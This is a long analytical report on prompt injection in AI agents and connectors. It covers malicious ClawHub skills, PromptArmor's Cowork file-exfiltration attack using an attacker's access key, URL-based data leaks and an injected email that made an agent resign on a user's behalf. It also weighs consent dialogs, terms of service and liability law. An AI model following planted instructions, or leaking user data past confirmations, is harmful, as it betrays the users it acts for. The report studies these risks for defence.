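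Nobody else seems to have repeated PromptArmor's count of changes, and press coverage such as The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) relies on the company's figures. The size of ChatGPT's app directory is easier to check. Wang and colleagues counted 888 apps on May 4, 2026, and PromptArmor's figure for early May is 1,014. The two are reasonably close given how fast the directory was growing, with 369 apps added in March alone.

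Growth matters more in ChatGPT than it would on a phone, because connected apps share one chat context and can influence each other through it. Although the attack works, Wang and colleagues found no one carrying it out. Of the 888 apps, 75 used the function that writes messages into the shared context, and the uses the researchers checked by hand were harmless. In the 806 pieces of app code they analyzed, no outside developer used the two undocumented settings that make the attack stronger.

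*MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) has the nearest independent figures on tool changes. It compared early and recent versions of MCP servers and found that developers had modified 32.5 percent of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1 percent. These servers differ from the connectors in Claude and ChatGPT, and their version histories don't match PromptArmor's six weeks, so the percentages can't be used to confirm each other, but they suggest that frequent change is normal for this kind of software.

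A larger study, *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), compared 37,160 pairs of successive versions from 8,900 servers in a public MCP registry. The registry keeps a history of each server's description, software packages and addresses, but not of its tool definitions, so even a user who checked it before every update would not learn from it that a tool had started doing something else.

### OpenClaw and its skills

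OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that went viral in the first half of 2026, leaves nearly all the assembly to its users. They extend it with skills, which are folders of written instructions for the agent and sometimes programs for it to run. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) distinguishes two ways an attacker can make a skill malicious, by putting harmful code in its programs or harmful directions in its written instructions. The survey *SoK* (2026) notes that OpenClaw runs a skill's code with the agent's full system permissions, so a single malicious skill can reach saved browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys to other accounts.

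Most people get their skills from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) copied the whole registry in March 2026 and found 48,682 skills by 17,130 authors. Only 44.3 percent contained executable code. The rest were plain text, which leaves an ordinary virus scanner little to analyze, even when the text contains instructions for an agent to steal passwords.

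By then, attackers had begun publishing malicious skills on ClawHub. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a campaign called ClawHavoc, which the firm Koi Security disclosed on February 1. By February 5, researchers had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The attackers imitated the names of popular skills and inflated their own skills' download counts and ratings. According to the paper, this took little effort because publishing required only a text file and an account more than a week old.

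The 1,184 skills equal 2.4 percent of the March total, but the registry was growing fast, so the share in early February may have been quite a bit higher. The other available figure is much higher. *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (2026) found that the platform's own signals marked more than 30 percent of the ClawHub skills it collected as suspicious or malicious. That share includes skills that only looked suspicious, and a warning does not prove an attack.

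The number of skills flagged as bad also depends heavily on the scanner. *After the Party* (2026) compared three security scanners on the 61,990 ClawHub skills that all of them covered, and they disagreed on 23,702, or 38 percent. One scanner's results are therefore not enough for a user to conclude that a skill is safe or for a researcher to determine the true rate of bad skills. The registry had also nearly doubled in 91 days, and more than half of the skills listed in June dated from the same two months.

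### What people actually install

All of these studies count the connectors and add-ons on offer, but use is far more concentrated. *After the Party* found that the top 10 percent of ClawHub skills received 46.93 percent of all downloads. A registry could therefore contain thousands of malicious skills that hardly anyone has installed, or a handful that many people have. Download counts are also unreliable when attackers inflate them, as they did in ClawHavoc.

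Even less is known about which combinations users install, though combinations determine much of the harm an injection can do. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) looked at pairs among 1,520 ClawHub skills, which can be paired in 1,154,440 ways. Such a study can show which pairs would be dangerous, but not whether anyone has installed both skills. The companies that run the agents are better placed to find out. Anthropic's *Observability for developers building connectors* (2026) introduced a dashboard that shows a connector's owner how many people use it and how often agents call its tools. Each owner sees only their own connector, but Anthropic could in principle count how many people have connected both a mailbox and a browser.

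Harm is even harder to count. The total of 1,184 ClawHavoc skills counts each skill once, however many wallets it emptied, so these skills could have robbed thousands of people or very few.

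## What specifications, product guidance, contracts and law assign to users

Who bore the loss from each theft by the ClawHavoc skills depends largely on documents that few users read. The MCP specification and the companies' help pages describe what users should do, and terms of service describe what they are responsible for. Payment law and product liability law determine who pays, and can override the terms. A user may follow every instruction and still have no claim against anyone, or ignore most of them and get a refund from the bank.

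### Consent in the MCP specification

Under the first safety principle in the MCP specification, users "must explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations". A host application must also obtain explicit consent before it exposes user data to a server or invokes any tool, and users should understand what each tool does before they authorize its use.

Taken literally, this standard is demanding. In the plumber errand, the user would have to foresee that a search for an invoice could end with the browser sending out a private note. A host application can record the user's click but has no way to record whether the user understood this.

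The consent principles also have less force than they appear to. The specification gives words such as MUST and SHOULD their technical meaning only in capitals, and the principles use lower case. The project concedes that the protocol cannot enforce them. A tool server receives the tool's name and inputs, but no proof that a person approved the call. The specification instead lists steps that developers SHOULD take, such as building robust consent flows. Under the internet convention it adopts, SHOULD lets a developer do otherwise for a good reason, after weighing the consequences.

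Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 release, again uses no wording stronger than SHOULD for approvals. A person should always be able to refuse a tool call, and applications should show the user a tool's inputs before sending them to the server, so that the user can spot data that is about to leak. The protocol doesn't mandate any particular way of involving the user. A host application that runs every tool without asking ignores the recommendations but can still conform to the standard.

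### What the help pages ask for

The companies that make host applications turn these principles into instructions. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* covers Cowork, in which Claude works through longer tasks with a person's files, browser and apps. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* covers the browser extension, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* covers ChatGPT's mode for browsing and acting online. Each instruction presupposes some knowledge:

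| Instruction | Company | What the user would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Give the agent only the access the task needs | OpenAI, Anthropic | Which accounts and folders the agent will use, and what sensitive material they contain |
| Connect only servers you trust | OpenAI | Who runs the server, what it does with data, and whether it has changed |
| Start with trusted sites | Anthropic | Whether strangers can put text on the site, as well as who owns it |
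| Review the details before confirming | OpenAI | What the right action would look like, and where each detail came from |
| Watch for files or sites you didn't mention | Anthropic | Which steps the task normally takes |
| Approve manually when mistakes would be hard to undo | Anthropic | Which actions will come up, before the task starts |
| Check the results of scheduled tasks | Anthropic | Whether the agent did anything that the results don't show |

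"Trusted" is the hardest of these words to apply. When OpenAI released its Atlas browser, Willison quoted the company's security chief as recommending that people let the agent use their signed-in accounts only for well-defined actions on "very trusted sites". The risk of prompt injection depends on who can write on the page. A user may completely trust the company that runs a webmail site or a shop, but strangers write the emails and customer reviews there.

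Some of the advice would rule out much of what people want an agent for. Anthropic strongly advises against using the Chrome extension for financial accounts, legal documents, medical information, work accounts with sensitive data, or sites that contain other people's personal information. The last category includes nearly every mailbox, shared calendar and social network.

Monitoring also takes time. OpenAI tells users to monitor the agent and stop it if anything seems suspicious. It says tasks usually take 5 to 30 minutes, and in mid-2026 a Plus subscription included 40 agent requests a month. Watching all 40 would take between 3 hours 20 minutes and 20 hours. For scheduled tasks, Anthropic accepts that nobody can watch in real time, and advises users not to schedule anything that sends messages, makes purchases or touches sensitive files.

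Even a careful user can misread a setting, because many protections have exceptions. In Cowork's automatic mode, a reviewer checks actions before they run, but it skips connector tools that the user has set to "Always allow" unless the connector marks them as destructive. Cowork asks before permanently deleting files, but not when Claude operates the computer by mouse and keyboard. Its limits on internet access don't apply to connectors, web search or the Chrome extension, so a user who restricts Claude to a few trusted websites would also have to know which tools the restriction doesn't cover.

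OpenAI used to direct people who wanted to add their own tool servers to a mode meant for specialists. In mid-2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* described it as "powerful but dangerous" and intended for developers who know how to configure and test apps safely. Plus subscribers could use it too, and OpenAI asked them to inspect the JSON, the structured text containing the exact inputs and outputs of each call. Users no longer have to turn on that mode, but they must read a warning for each server and tick a box labeled "I understand and want to continue". OpenAI now also says that Pro subscribers can connect custom servers only for reading. That limit protects people whether or not they understood the warning, although a search query can still carry private data to the server.

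Google and Microsoft make similar requests of users. In December 2025, Google's description of the security of its Chrome agent listed purchases, payments and messages among the steps that need the user's confirmation. In November 2025, Microsoft introduced experimental agent features in Windows and advised people to turn them on only if they understood the security implications, including the risk of injected instructions.

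In companies, part of this work falls to administrators. In its *App Security Whitepaper*, OpenAI asks them to monitor for prompt injection, malicious servers, harmful mistakes by the model and misleading app interfaces that could encourage unsafe actions. Misleading interfaces are a particular problem when users are told to review actions before confirming them, because users have to judge an action partly by what the app shows on screen.

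### Watching for suspicious actions

Anthropic launched Cowork in January 2026 as an agent for people who don't program. On the product's help page, it asked them to monitor Claude for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". PromptArmor soon published an attack with very few signs that such a user could notice.

Anthropic's Cowork allowed code run by Claude to contact only a short list of internet addresses, to stop it from sending data to strangers. Willison (2026) explains in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that the list included Anthropic's own service. PromptArmor hid instructions in a file that the victim gave Claude to analyze, telling Claude to upload the largest file it could find to Anthropic's file service with the attacker's access key. The file then ended up in the attacker's Anthropic account. A user who watched closely would have seen Claude send a file to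 Anthropic, and would have had to notice that the key wasn't theirs to recognize the theft.

Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* reports that researchers first found the flaw in Anthropic's programming agent in October 2025. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic had acknowledged the flaw but not fixed it. PromptArmor also pointed out that Anthropic advised people to keep sensitive files away from Cowork while encouraging them to use it to organize their desktops.

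Two days before writing about the attack, Willison wrote that it was not fair to tell "regular non-programmer users" to watch for signs of prompt injection. PromptArmor made the same point about people without technical training. Neither had tested how well such people spot the signs, but the upload attack shows that in some cases the screen may not contain a sign they could recognize.

In late November 2026 the sentence was still on Anthropic's page. Anthropic now also tells users that they "shouldn't expect to validate every individual command". It gives them more concrete signs to look for, such as Claude opening files or websites they never mentioned, or a task growing beyond what they asked for. For the browser, Anthropic also lists sudden talk of unrelated topics and requests for sensitive information. These signs are more useful than the original phrase because a person can notice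 that Claude has opened a strange website without knowing what an injection is. They work best against clumsy attacks, whereas in the plumber example the agent reads mail, opens a note and visits a web page, as it would have done anyway. Anthropic also concedes that Claude could act on planted instructions "before you notice".

There is a reasonable case for such warnings. Willison himself calls Anthropic's warning honest, because the company can filter out many attacks but cannot guarantee that it will stop every future one. Removing the warning would leave users less informed without making them safer.

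OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* argues that users should be able to decide for themselves whether to accept risks the industry hasn't fully addressed, since some may be comfortable with them. The company puts a shield with an exclamation mark next to features that carry such risks, most often prompt injection. Leaving the choice to users seems right for someone who wants an agent to sort recipes and has nothing valuable connected to it. Banning the feature for everyone would deprive that person of something useful and protect them from very little.

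To choose well, though, people need to know roughly how likely a loss is and how large it could be, and the label includes neither. Anthropic reports that its current configuration of Claude in Chrome let through less than 0.08 percent of attacks in internal tests with Claude Opus 4.8. But those tests combined known techniques, and the figure is a rate per attack, so a user's own risk also depends on how many attacks they encounter and whether the attackers adapt.

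Both arguments support telling people about the risk before they turn a feature on, but give much less support to relying on those people to catch an attack while the agent is working.

### Design first, warnings last

Safety engineers have long ranked protective measures by how much they depend on people's attention. The international machinery standard, ISO 12100, in its 2010 edition, sets out three steps in a fixed order:

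1. Design the hazard out, or reduce it through the design itself.
2. Add guards and other protective devices against the hazards that remain.
3. Inform users about the risk that is still left.

The standard states that information for users must not replace the first two steps. A press that can't close on a hand is safe even when the operator is tired, while a warning sign only helps if the operator heeds it every time they reach in. The EU's 2006 Machinery Directive makes the same order a legal duty. It doesn't cover chat assistants, but it provides a benchmark for them.

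For the errand with the planted email, the first step could be a host application that can't submit web forms once the agent has read a stranger's message. The second could be an automatic reviewer that stops the submission. The third includes a notice that the user should watch for suspicious behavior. A confirmation dialog is harder to classify because it holds the action back like a guard, but protects only if the user reads it and understands what is wrong.

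Anthropic and OpenAI have built in some protections as well as warning users. Anthropic keeps Claude off some kinds of websites and runs Cowork's code in an isolated environment, and OpenAI blocks some especially risky actions instead of asking users to approve them. It is an open question whether the companies have done as much as they reasonably can before leaving the rest to users. They can reply that an agent without a browser is a poor agent. Under ISO 12100, designers should consider whether a machine can still do its job, but safety ranks higher. A warning on a help page is not enough to justify an agent that can both read mail from strangers and submit forms.

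In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when designers leave a human operator as the last safeguard, people often blame the operator for an accident, even if the operator had little control over the automated system. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Elish's cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, where the crew had to take over suddenly when the autopilot disconnected.

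A user who clicks "Allow" on an injected action is in a similar position. The log will record the approval, but may not record that the dialog left out the text that caused the request. The user also has less training than a pilot or a reactor operator. But users chose the connections and could have done without the product. Someone who reads the warnings and then selects "Skip all approvals" has knowingly accepted more of the risk. Elish's concept fits best where a user followed the ordinary setup and then missed something the screen barely showed.

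### What users agree to answer for

The companies' contracts assign users broad responsibility. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) makes users responsible for "all Actions", including things Claude does on their behalf. Users also acknowledge that actions may not "operate as you intended" and that they shouldn't rely on them without independently confirming their accuracy. That advice is sensible for answers, which a person can check before using, but it is too late to check once an agent has sent an email or paid a bill.

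OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, contain a new section on dots, its personal agents. It states, "You are responsible for actions they take", and requires users to provide oversight suited to the task, set appropriate limits and review what their dots do. For connected apps, OpenAI makes users "solely responsible" for the actions they take. It also tells them, in capital letters, not to enable an app unless they know and trust the service behind it and have reviewed its terms and privacy policy.

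It is unclear whether these clauses cover injected actions. Both companies' terms refer to actions taken on the user's behalf, and an agent that sends someone's account details to a thief is hardly acting on their behalf in the ordinary sense. A company could reply that the agent was carrying out the user's task and made a mistake. Anthropic's terms make the user responsible for "all Actions", which is broad enough to support that reading. Courts in many legal systems interpret unclear terms in consumer contracts in the consumer's favor. Neither company's terms address injected actions specifically, and no court appears to have decided how the clauses apply to them.

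As far as the law allows, Anthropic's terms also limit what a user could recover from the company and require the user to cover its losses from claims related to their use of the service. Anthropic provides its services "as is" and caps its total liability at $100 or the fees from the previous six months, whichever is greater. For a Pro subscriber paying $20 a month, the cap is $120. If a prompt injection made an agent send harmful messages to everyone in a user's address book, and one of the recipients sued Anthropic, the company could try to pass the cost on to the user who was attacked.

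Other providers have similar terms. Loyal Agents, a project on the duties that agents owe their users, compared the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok as of April 2026. It found that all four shifted risk to users and none accepted a duty of loyalty. Paying for a subscription made no material difference. Google capped its liability at the greater of $200 or twelve months of fees, and xAI at the greater of $100 or the fees paid. A company could promise more, such as to confirm certain actions or to meet a defined standard of care in handling a user's affairs. So could a business that builds an agent on another company's model.

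These contracts bind the user and the AI company. They don't bind the user's bank, which has its own legal duties.

### When an injected agent buys something

In November 2026 OpenAI began letting its Dots AI agents make purchases. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a digital wallet, available at first to Pro subscribers in the United States, that lets an agent pay without seeing the card number. The wallet requires a security check for each purchase and keeps the card's existing protections for "eligible disputes". *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that users review the items and the total, choose a card, and approve with their face or fingerprint. OpenAI's terms make users responsible for the transaction if something goes wrong and direct them to raise errors promptly with the bank or payment provider.

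Under US law, the bank's duty depends on whether the payment was authorized. For debit cards and bank transfers, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its Regulation E define a transfer as unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. The law then limits the consumer's loss, often to $50 or less if they report it promptly. The bank has to prove that the transfer was authorized, and it can't make the consumer bear more of the loss for being careless. Consumers can't waive these rights by contract.

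An important exception makes consumers liable for transfers by anyone they give the means to use the account, until they tell the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The regulator's official commentary applies this even when that person exceeds what the consumer allowed, giving a family member and a co-worker as examples.

Neither the statute nor the commentary was written with AI agents in mind, and an injected purchase that the user never approved could fall under any of three readings:

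- The consumer initiated the payment, with the agent as a tool. It then counts as authorized, and the consumer bears the loss.
- The company that runs the agent initiated it, using access that the consumer had provided. The agent exceeded its authority, and under the exception the consumer probably still bears the loss.
- The attacker initiated it by planting the text. The attacker had no authority, and the bank owes a refund.

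The last reading seems closest to what happened, since the attacker decided on the payment and the consumer never gave the attacker access to anything. The official commentary also offers some support, since it treats a transfer as unauthorized if a thief obtained the card or code by fraud. But the attacker never held the card or code, and a bank could point out that the consumer deliberately gave the agent the ability to pay. No court appears to have chosen among these readings.

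The Truth in Lending Act caps a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorized use at $50. A use counts as unauthorized only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. Apparent authority exists when a cardholder's conduct gives others good reason to believe that someone may act for the cardholder, and it largely depends on state law. A seller could argue that giving a shopping agent a card creates apparent authority. Cardholders have a separate right to dispute charges for goods that never arrived or weren't what the seller agreed to deliver, so a user whose agent was tricked into ordering from a fake shop may be able to recover the money even if the payment was authorized. An order for real goods that an honest shop delivered to the attacker's address would be harder to dispute on those grounds.

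A security check for each purchase should stop many injected purchases, because the user can see that they never wanted a gift card. But if one gets through, the user has approved it with a fingerprint, so a claim that somebody else initiated the payment is much weaker. The case then resembles an ordinary scam in which the victim pays the thief, and US law gives such victims far less protection.

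Banks also lack the information to tell these cases apart. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes a banking conference panel on how banks could verify what a shopper had delegated, since a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized. Steele writes that OpenAI wants agents to eventually have more control over purchases. If users approved fewer individual purchases, more disputes would depend on their original instructions. Wagman's *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026) distinguishes authorization to spend from authorization to judge.

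### The same purchase in Europe

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with their bank or other payment provider. For most online payments, the provider must also require strong authentication tied to the exact amount and recipient. A record of the authentication doesn't necessarily prove that the payer authorized the payment. If they didn't, the provider normally has to refund it by the end of the next business day. The payer bears at most €50 of the loss, or £35 under the UK's version of the rules, unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

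If an injected agent pays without the user authenticating the payment, the bank may struggle to show that the user consented, though it could succeed if the user had earlier agreed to let the agent pay within certain limits. The bank might also argue that giving payment credentials to an agent was grossly negligent. The directive sets a high threshold for gross negligence, and its example is keeping the security code next to the card, where a thief could easily find it. Connecting a widely advertised agent through its official setup looks far less careless, though there seems to be no ruling on this.

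If the user approves the payment themselves, they have probably authorized it, even if an attacker deceived them. Britain gives some of these victims more protection. Since October 2024, banks there have had to reimburse most consumers whom fraudsters trick into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim, unless the consumer was grossly negligent. The scheme doesn't cover card payments.

The scheme might well help the user whose agent has put an attacker's account number in the household note. If the user copies that number into their banking app, they have been deceived into sending money to the wrong person, which the scheme is meant to address.

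If the agent makes the transfer itself, the user hasn't been deceived into paying, because they made no payment decision. They would have to argue that the transfer was unauthorized, while the bank could argue that the user had authorized the agent. If the bank won, the user might have no protection under either set of rules, because the payment would count as authorized but not as the result of a trick played on them.

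In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank must generally carry out a customer's own clear instruction, even when a fraudster has deceived the customer into giving it. The court treated an instruction from an agent who lacks authority differently, because it isn't really the customer's instruction. The court had human agents in mind, and no court in the UK or the EU appears to have decided whether a hijacked AI agent acts with the customer's authority.

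### Product liability in the EU from December 2026

A user who can't recover a loss from the bank might turn to the company that made the agent. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof that they were careless, and it expressly counts software as a product. Manufacturers can't exclude this liability by contract, so a clause that makes users act "at their own risk" is no defence to such a claim.

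The directive covers a limited range of harm, however:

| What the injected action does | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| Deletes family photos | Yes, as destruction of data not used for professional purposes |
| Damages a device in the home | Yes, as property damage, unless the device is the defective product itself |
| Buys something or transfers money | Probably not, as a purely financial loss |
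| Sends private notes to a stranger | Not by itself, as an infringement of privacy |

The thefts that people fear most from prompt injection therefore mostly fall outside that law. Victims would have to rely on other law, such as contract, negligence or data protection.

Where the directive does apply, it deals with combinations more directly than the terms of service do. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court deciding this must consider the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it, including products connected to it. A company that runs a directory of 950 servers would have difficulty arguing that it couldn't foresee someone combining a mailbox with a browser. The user's choice of a combination therefore does not necessarily relieve the manufacturer of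 the duty to make its own product safe in it.

Liability for a faulty connector is less certain. The manufacturer of the host application is liable for a connected component if it supplied the component or consented to the connection. But under the directive's preamble, merely making a connection technically possible doesn't count as consent. The case for consent is stronger for a connector that Anthropic reviews and lists than for a server whose address the user types in. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so it may not cover the volunteer who wrote a notes server.

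The directive treats warnings much as ISO 12100 does. Courts have to take a product's instructions and presentation into account, but the preamble says that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The attacker's part in the harm doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability either, and the preamble gives the example of a third party exploiting a security weakness. Manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but this would be difficult to use for a risk that the company describes on its own help page.

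A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. The preamble's example is someone who negligently fails to install an update that would have prevented the harm. Noticing that a file upload uses the wrong access key is much harder than installing an update, which takes a click and no judgment, and it would be harsh to call a layperson negligent for missing it. A manufacturer would have a better argument against someone who chose "Skip all approvals" for a folder containing their only copies of family photos, or who approved a dialog that clearly showed the photos would be deleted.

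The injured person could have difficulty proving any of this, because the company holds the records of what the agent read and did. The directive lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the claim looks plausible. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect that the claimant has shown to be likely. No court has yet applied these rules to an AI agent, or decided whether a user who misses the signs of an injection is at fault.

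## System tests of whether agents ask before acting

Agents sometimes act without asking, and it would be hard to blame a user for an injected action that the product never asked them to approve. When agents do ask, the dialog may leave out the important facts, the user may allow the action anyway, or the agent may find another way to do what the user refused.

Suppose the planted email has persuaded the agent to enter the account details from the user's notes on the attacker's web page. The chance that a confirmation dialog prevents this is a product of four probabilities:

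P(stopped) = P(asks) × P(shows | asks) × P(refuses | asks, shows) × P(holds | asks, shows, refuses)

The vertical bar means "given that". In the invoice errand, the four conditions are:

- Asks: a dialog appears before the agent submits the form. None will appear if the product treats the form as routine, or if a standing permission already covers it.
- Shows: the dialog includes the attacker's web address and the account details. A dialog that only mentions processing an invoice fails here.
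- Refuses: the user realizes that looking up a due date doesn't require sending anyone these details, and clicks "Deny".
- Holds: the agent gives up on sending the details and doesn't try again through another tool.

If each probability were 90 percent, the dialog would stop about 66 percent of injected actions (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66) and let about a third through. The product can't be larger than its smallest factor, so even a very attentive user can't make up for a dialog that rarely appears. The formula slightly understates the protection, because some users will refuse even a vague dialog if something seems off. It also assumes that the attack has already worked on the model, so the risk from one planted email is the probability of that happening multiplied by 1 − P(stopped).

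Only experiments with people can show how often users refuse. The other three probabilities depend mostly on the product, and OpenAI has published several tests of whether its agents ask before acting.

### Confirmation recall

Confirmation recall is the share of actions needing approval for which the agent stops to ask. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a report on the safety tests of ChatGPT's agent mode, gave recall as 91.0 percent overall and 99.9 to 100 percent for three kinds of critical action. OpenAI considered the overall figure an underestimate because many of the apparent failures were errors in the test.

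Newer models have since replaced that one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) give later results for agents that operate a computer:

| Action | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial transactions | 100.0% | 100% | 98% |
| High-stakes communications | 99.9% | 98% | 99% |
| Editing permissions, such as who can open a document | 100.0% | – | – |
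| General | 91.0% | 94% | 93% |

The models almost always asked before making payments or sending important messages. In the general test, the newer models still failed to ask 6 or 7 times in 100. That is only slightly better than in 2025, and OpenAI may have changed the test in between. Recall also doesn't measure unnecessary questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100 percent but be nearly useless.

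The 2025 card reports these results under the heading "Agent makes a mistake", with the example of an agent buying the wrong product. It also lists confirmations among the defenses against prompt injection and points to the same results there, but OpenAI does not present them as results from tests in which the agent was under attack.

This matters because OpenAI trained the model itself to decide when to ask. An email that leads the model to treat sending account details as a normal part of handling invoices may also lead it to treat this step as needing no approval. Recall under attack could therefore be much lower than recall in ordinary work. A confirmation dialog that the host application's code shows whenever the agent submits a form wouldn't have this weakness.

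An average can also hide the gap that an attacker would use. If an agent always asked before nine equally common kinds of action and never before a tenth, its recall would be 90 percent, but an attacker who used only the tenth kind would never trigger a dialog.

### Asking under attack

The 2025 card reports separate tests of resistance to injections, using the model without the product's other protections. In artificial examples for its text browser, the model ignored 99.5 percent of irrelevant instructions and attempted data thefts. In the visual browser, where it works from what is on screen, it resisted 95 percent of irrelevant instructions and 78 percent of attempts to steal data already in the conversation. It resisted only 67 percent of attacks that required it to fetch the data first, as in the invoice errand. OpenAI's earlier browsing agent, Operator, resisted 75 percent of these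 attacks with the o3 model.

Multiplying the 33 percent attack success rate by the 9 percent rate of missed confirmations gives 3 percent, but this is the share of attacks that would go through without a question only if being fooled does not affect whether the model asks.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a case where asking before acting seems to have failed. OpenAI trained an automated attacker to find injections that worked on the agent in its Atlas browser. One was an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and resigned on the user's behalf. The post lists sending an email among the actions that agents are designed to confirm with the user, but its account of the attack doesn't mention a confirmation.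 OpenAI used the attack to strengthen the agent's defenses.

Models have since become much more resistant to prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, reports that the new version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000 against known attacks through connectors. Attacks devised by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, succeeded more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) puts their average success rate against the earlier version of Sol at 3.77 percent, and notes that this isn't the probability of a real breach. The rate for the newer GPT-6 Astra was 0.21 percent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

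Success rates per attempt understate the risk when an attacker can keep trying. On a set of 1,810 attacks that the security company Gray Swan collected, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5 percent for Astra and 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. VentureBeat reports a steeper rise in Anthropic's tests from February 2026. A single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

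The Astra card also measures how much a confirmation policy helps. The policy is a set of instructions telling the model when it must get the user's approval. OpenAI gave agents tasks in realistic workplace software, with and without this policy, and counted the harmful outcomes:

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, without policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
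|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmful outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

For Sol, the policy prevented about four fifths of the unauthorized transactions but less than two fifths of the data leaks. For Astra, it made no real difference to leaks. One likely reason is that a purchase has an obvious moment to ask, whereas data can leave in a step that looks routine. Ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions made these tasks difficult, and OpenAI doesn't mention planted text, so they too mainly test for the agent's own mistakes.

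The closest thing to a test of whether agents ask for confirmation when under attack involved dots, OpenAI's always-on personal agents, which run on Astra. The attacking model, GPT-Red, had access to the confirmation policy and the user's task, and could design its emails around them. In each of 100 runs, a dot received 334 harmless emails and 166 attacks. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded, and neither did any of 2,638 attempts in which GPT-Red kept refining a single email. In the runs that OpenAI inspected, dots commonly did not take the risky action and instead notified or asked the user.

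This is strong evidence of resistance to attackers like GPT-Red, but the effective sample is smaller than 16,600 because all the attacks in one run targeted the same agent. With no failures in 100 independent runs, the true failure rate per run could still be as high as 3 percent (at 95 percent confidence). The result also doesn't distinguish attacks that the model ignored from those that a question to the user would have stopped. Human testers did find weaknesses in how dots asked before disclosing sensitive information. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy, which resolved the problems in the scenarios it retested, even when the user had told the dot never to ask. Some known attacks remained, but they typically needed a lot of preparation plus either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques.

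### Watch Mode and Safe Url

In July 2025, ChatGPT agent also had a Watch Mode. When the agent used the visual browser on a sensitive site, such as a signed-in email or bank account, it paused whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation. This gave the user a chance to notice an injected action even if no dialog appeared. But software can detect whether someone is at the keyboard much more easily than whether they are following what the agent does. Such a rule also seems hard to apply to an agent like a dot, which is supposed to keep working while its owner is away.

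Safe Url deals with data leaks through web addresses, which even an attentive user could miss. Loading a page or image sends its address to the site that hosts it, and the address can contain data. If an injection gets the agent to load an image from an address ending in the user's account number, the attacker can read the number in the site's logs, and the user may see nothing.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a list of trusted sites isn't enough, because many respectable sites have links that forward visitors elsewhere, and an attacker can route the request through one. OpenAI checks the exact address against an index of the public web, which a separate program compiles without access to anyone's conversations. An address in the index is unlikely to contain the user's account number, so the agent may load it automatically. If the address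 isn't there, the product either directs the agent to another site or warns the user.

The check doesn't rely on the model's judgment, so an injection that persuades the model can't stop the check from asking the user. Its dialog also presents the facts fairly well. It displays the address and a notice that the link isn't verified and may include information from the conversation, and it lets the user copy or open the link. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that when the system detects that information from the conversation would go to a third party, it either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. The same protection covers searches and page visits in ChatGPT's research mode.

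OpenAI says Safe Url aims to stop quiet leaks through the address itself and doesn't make a page's content trustworthy. A web form can send its contents separately from the address, so checking addresses wouldn't necessarily stop the theft in the invoice errand. Neither post includes figures on how often the system misses a leak or how often users open an unverified link anyway.

Most dialogs describe an action in words, and the description may not match what will run. OpenAI advises users to review these requests carefully, but users can only check what the dialog shows.

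### After a refusal

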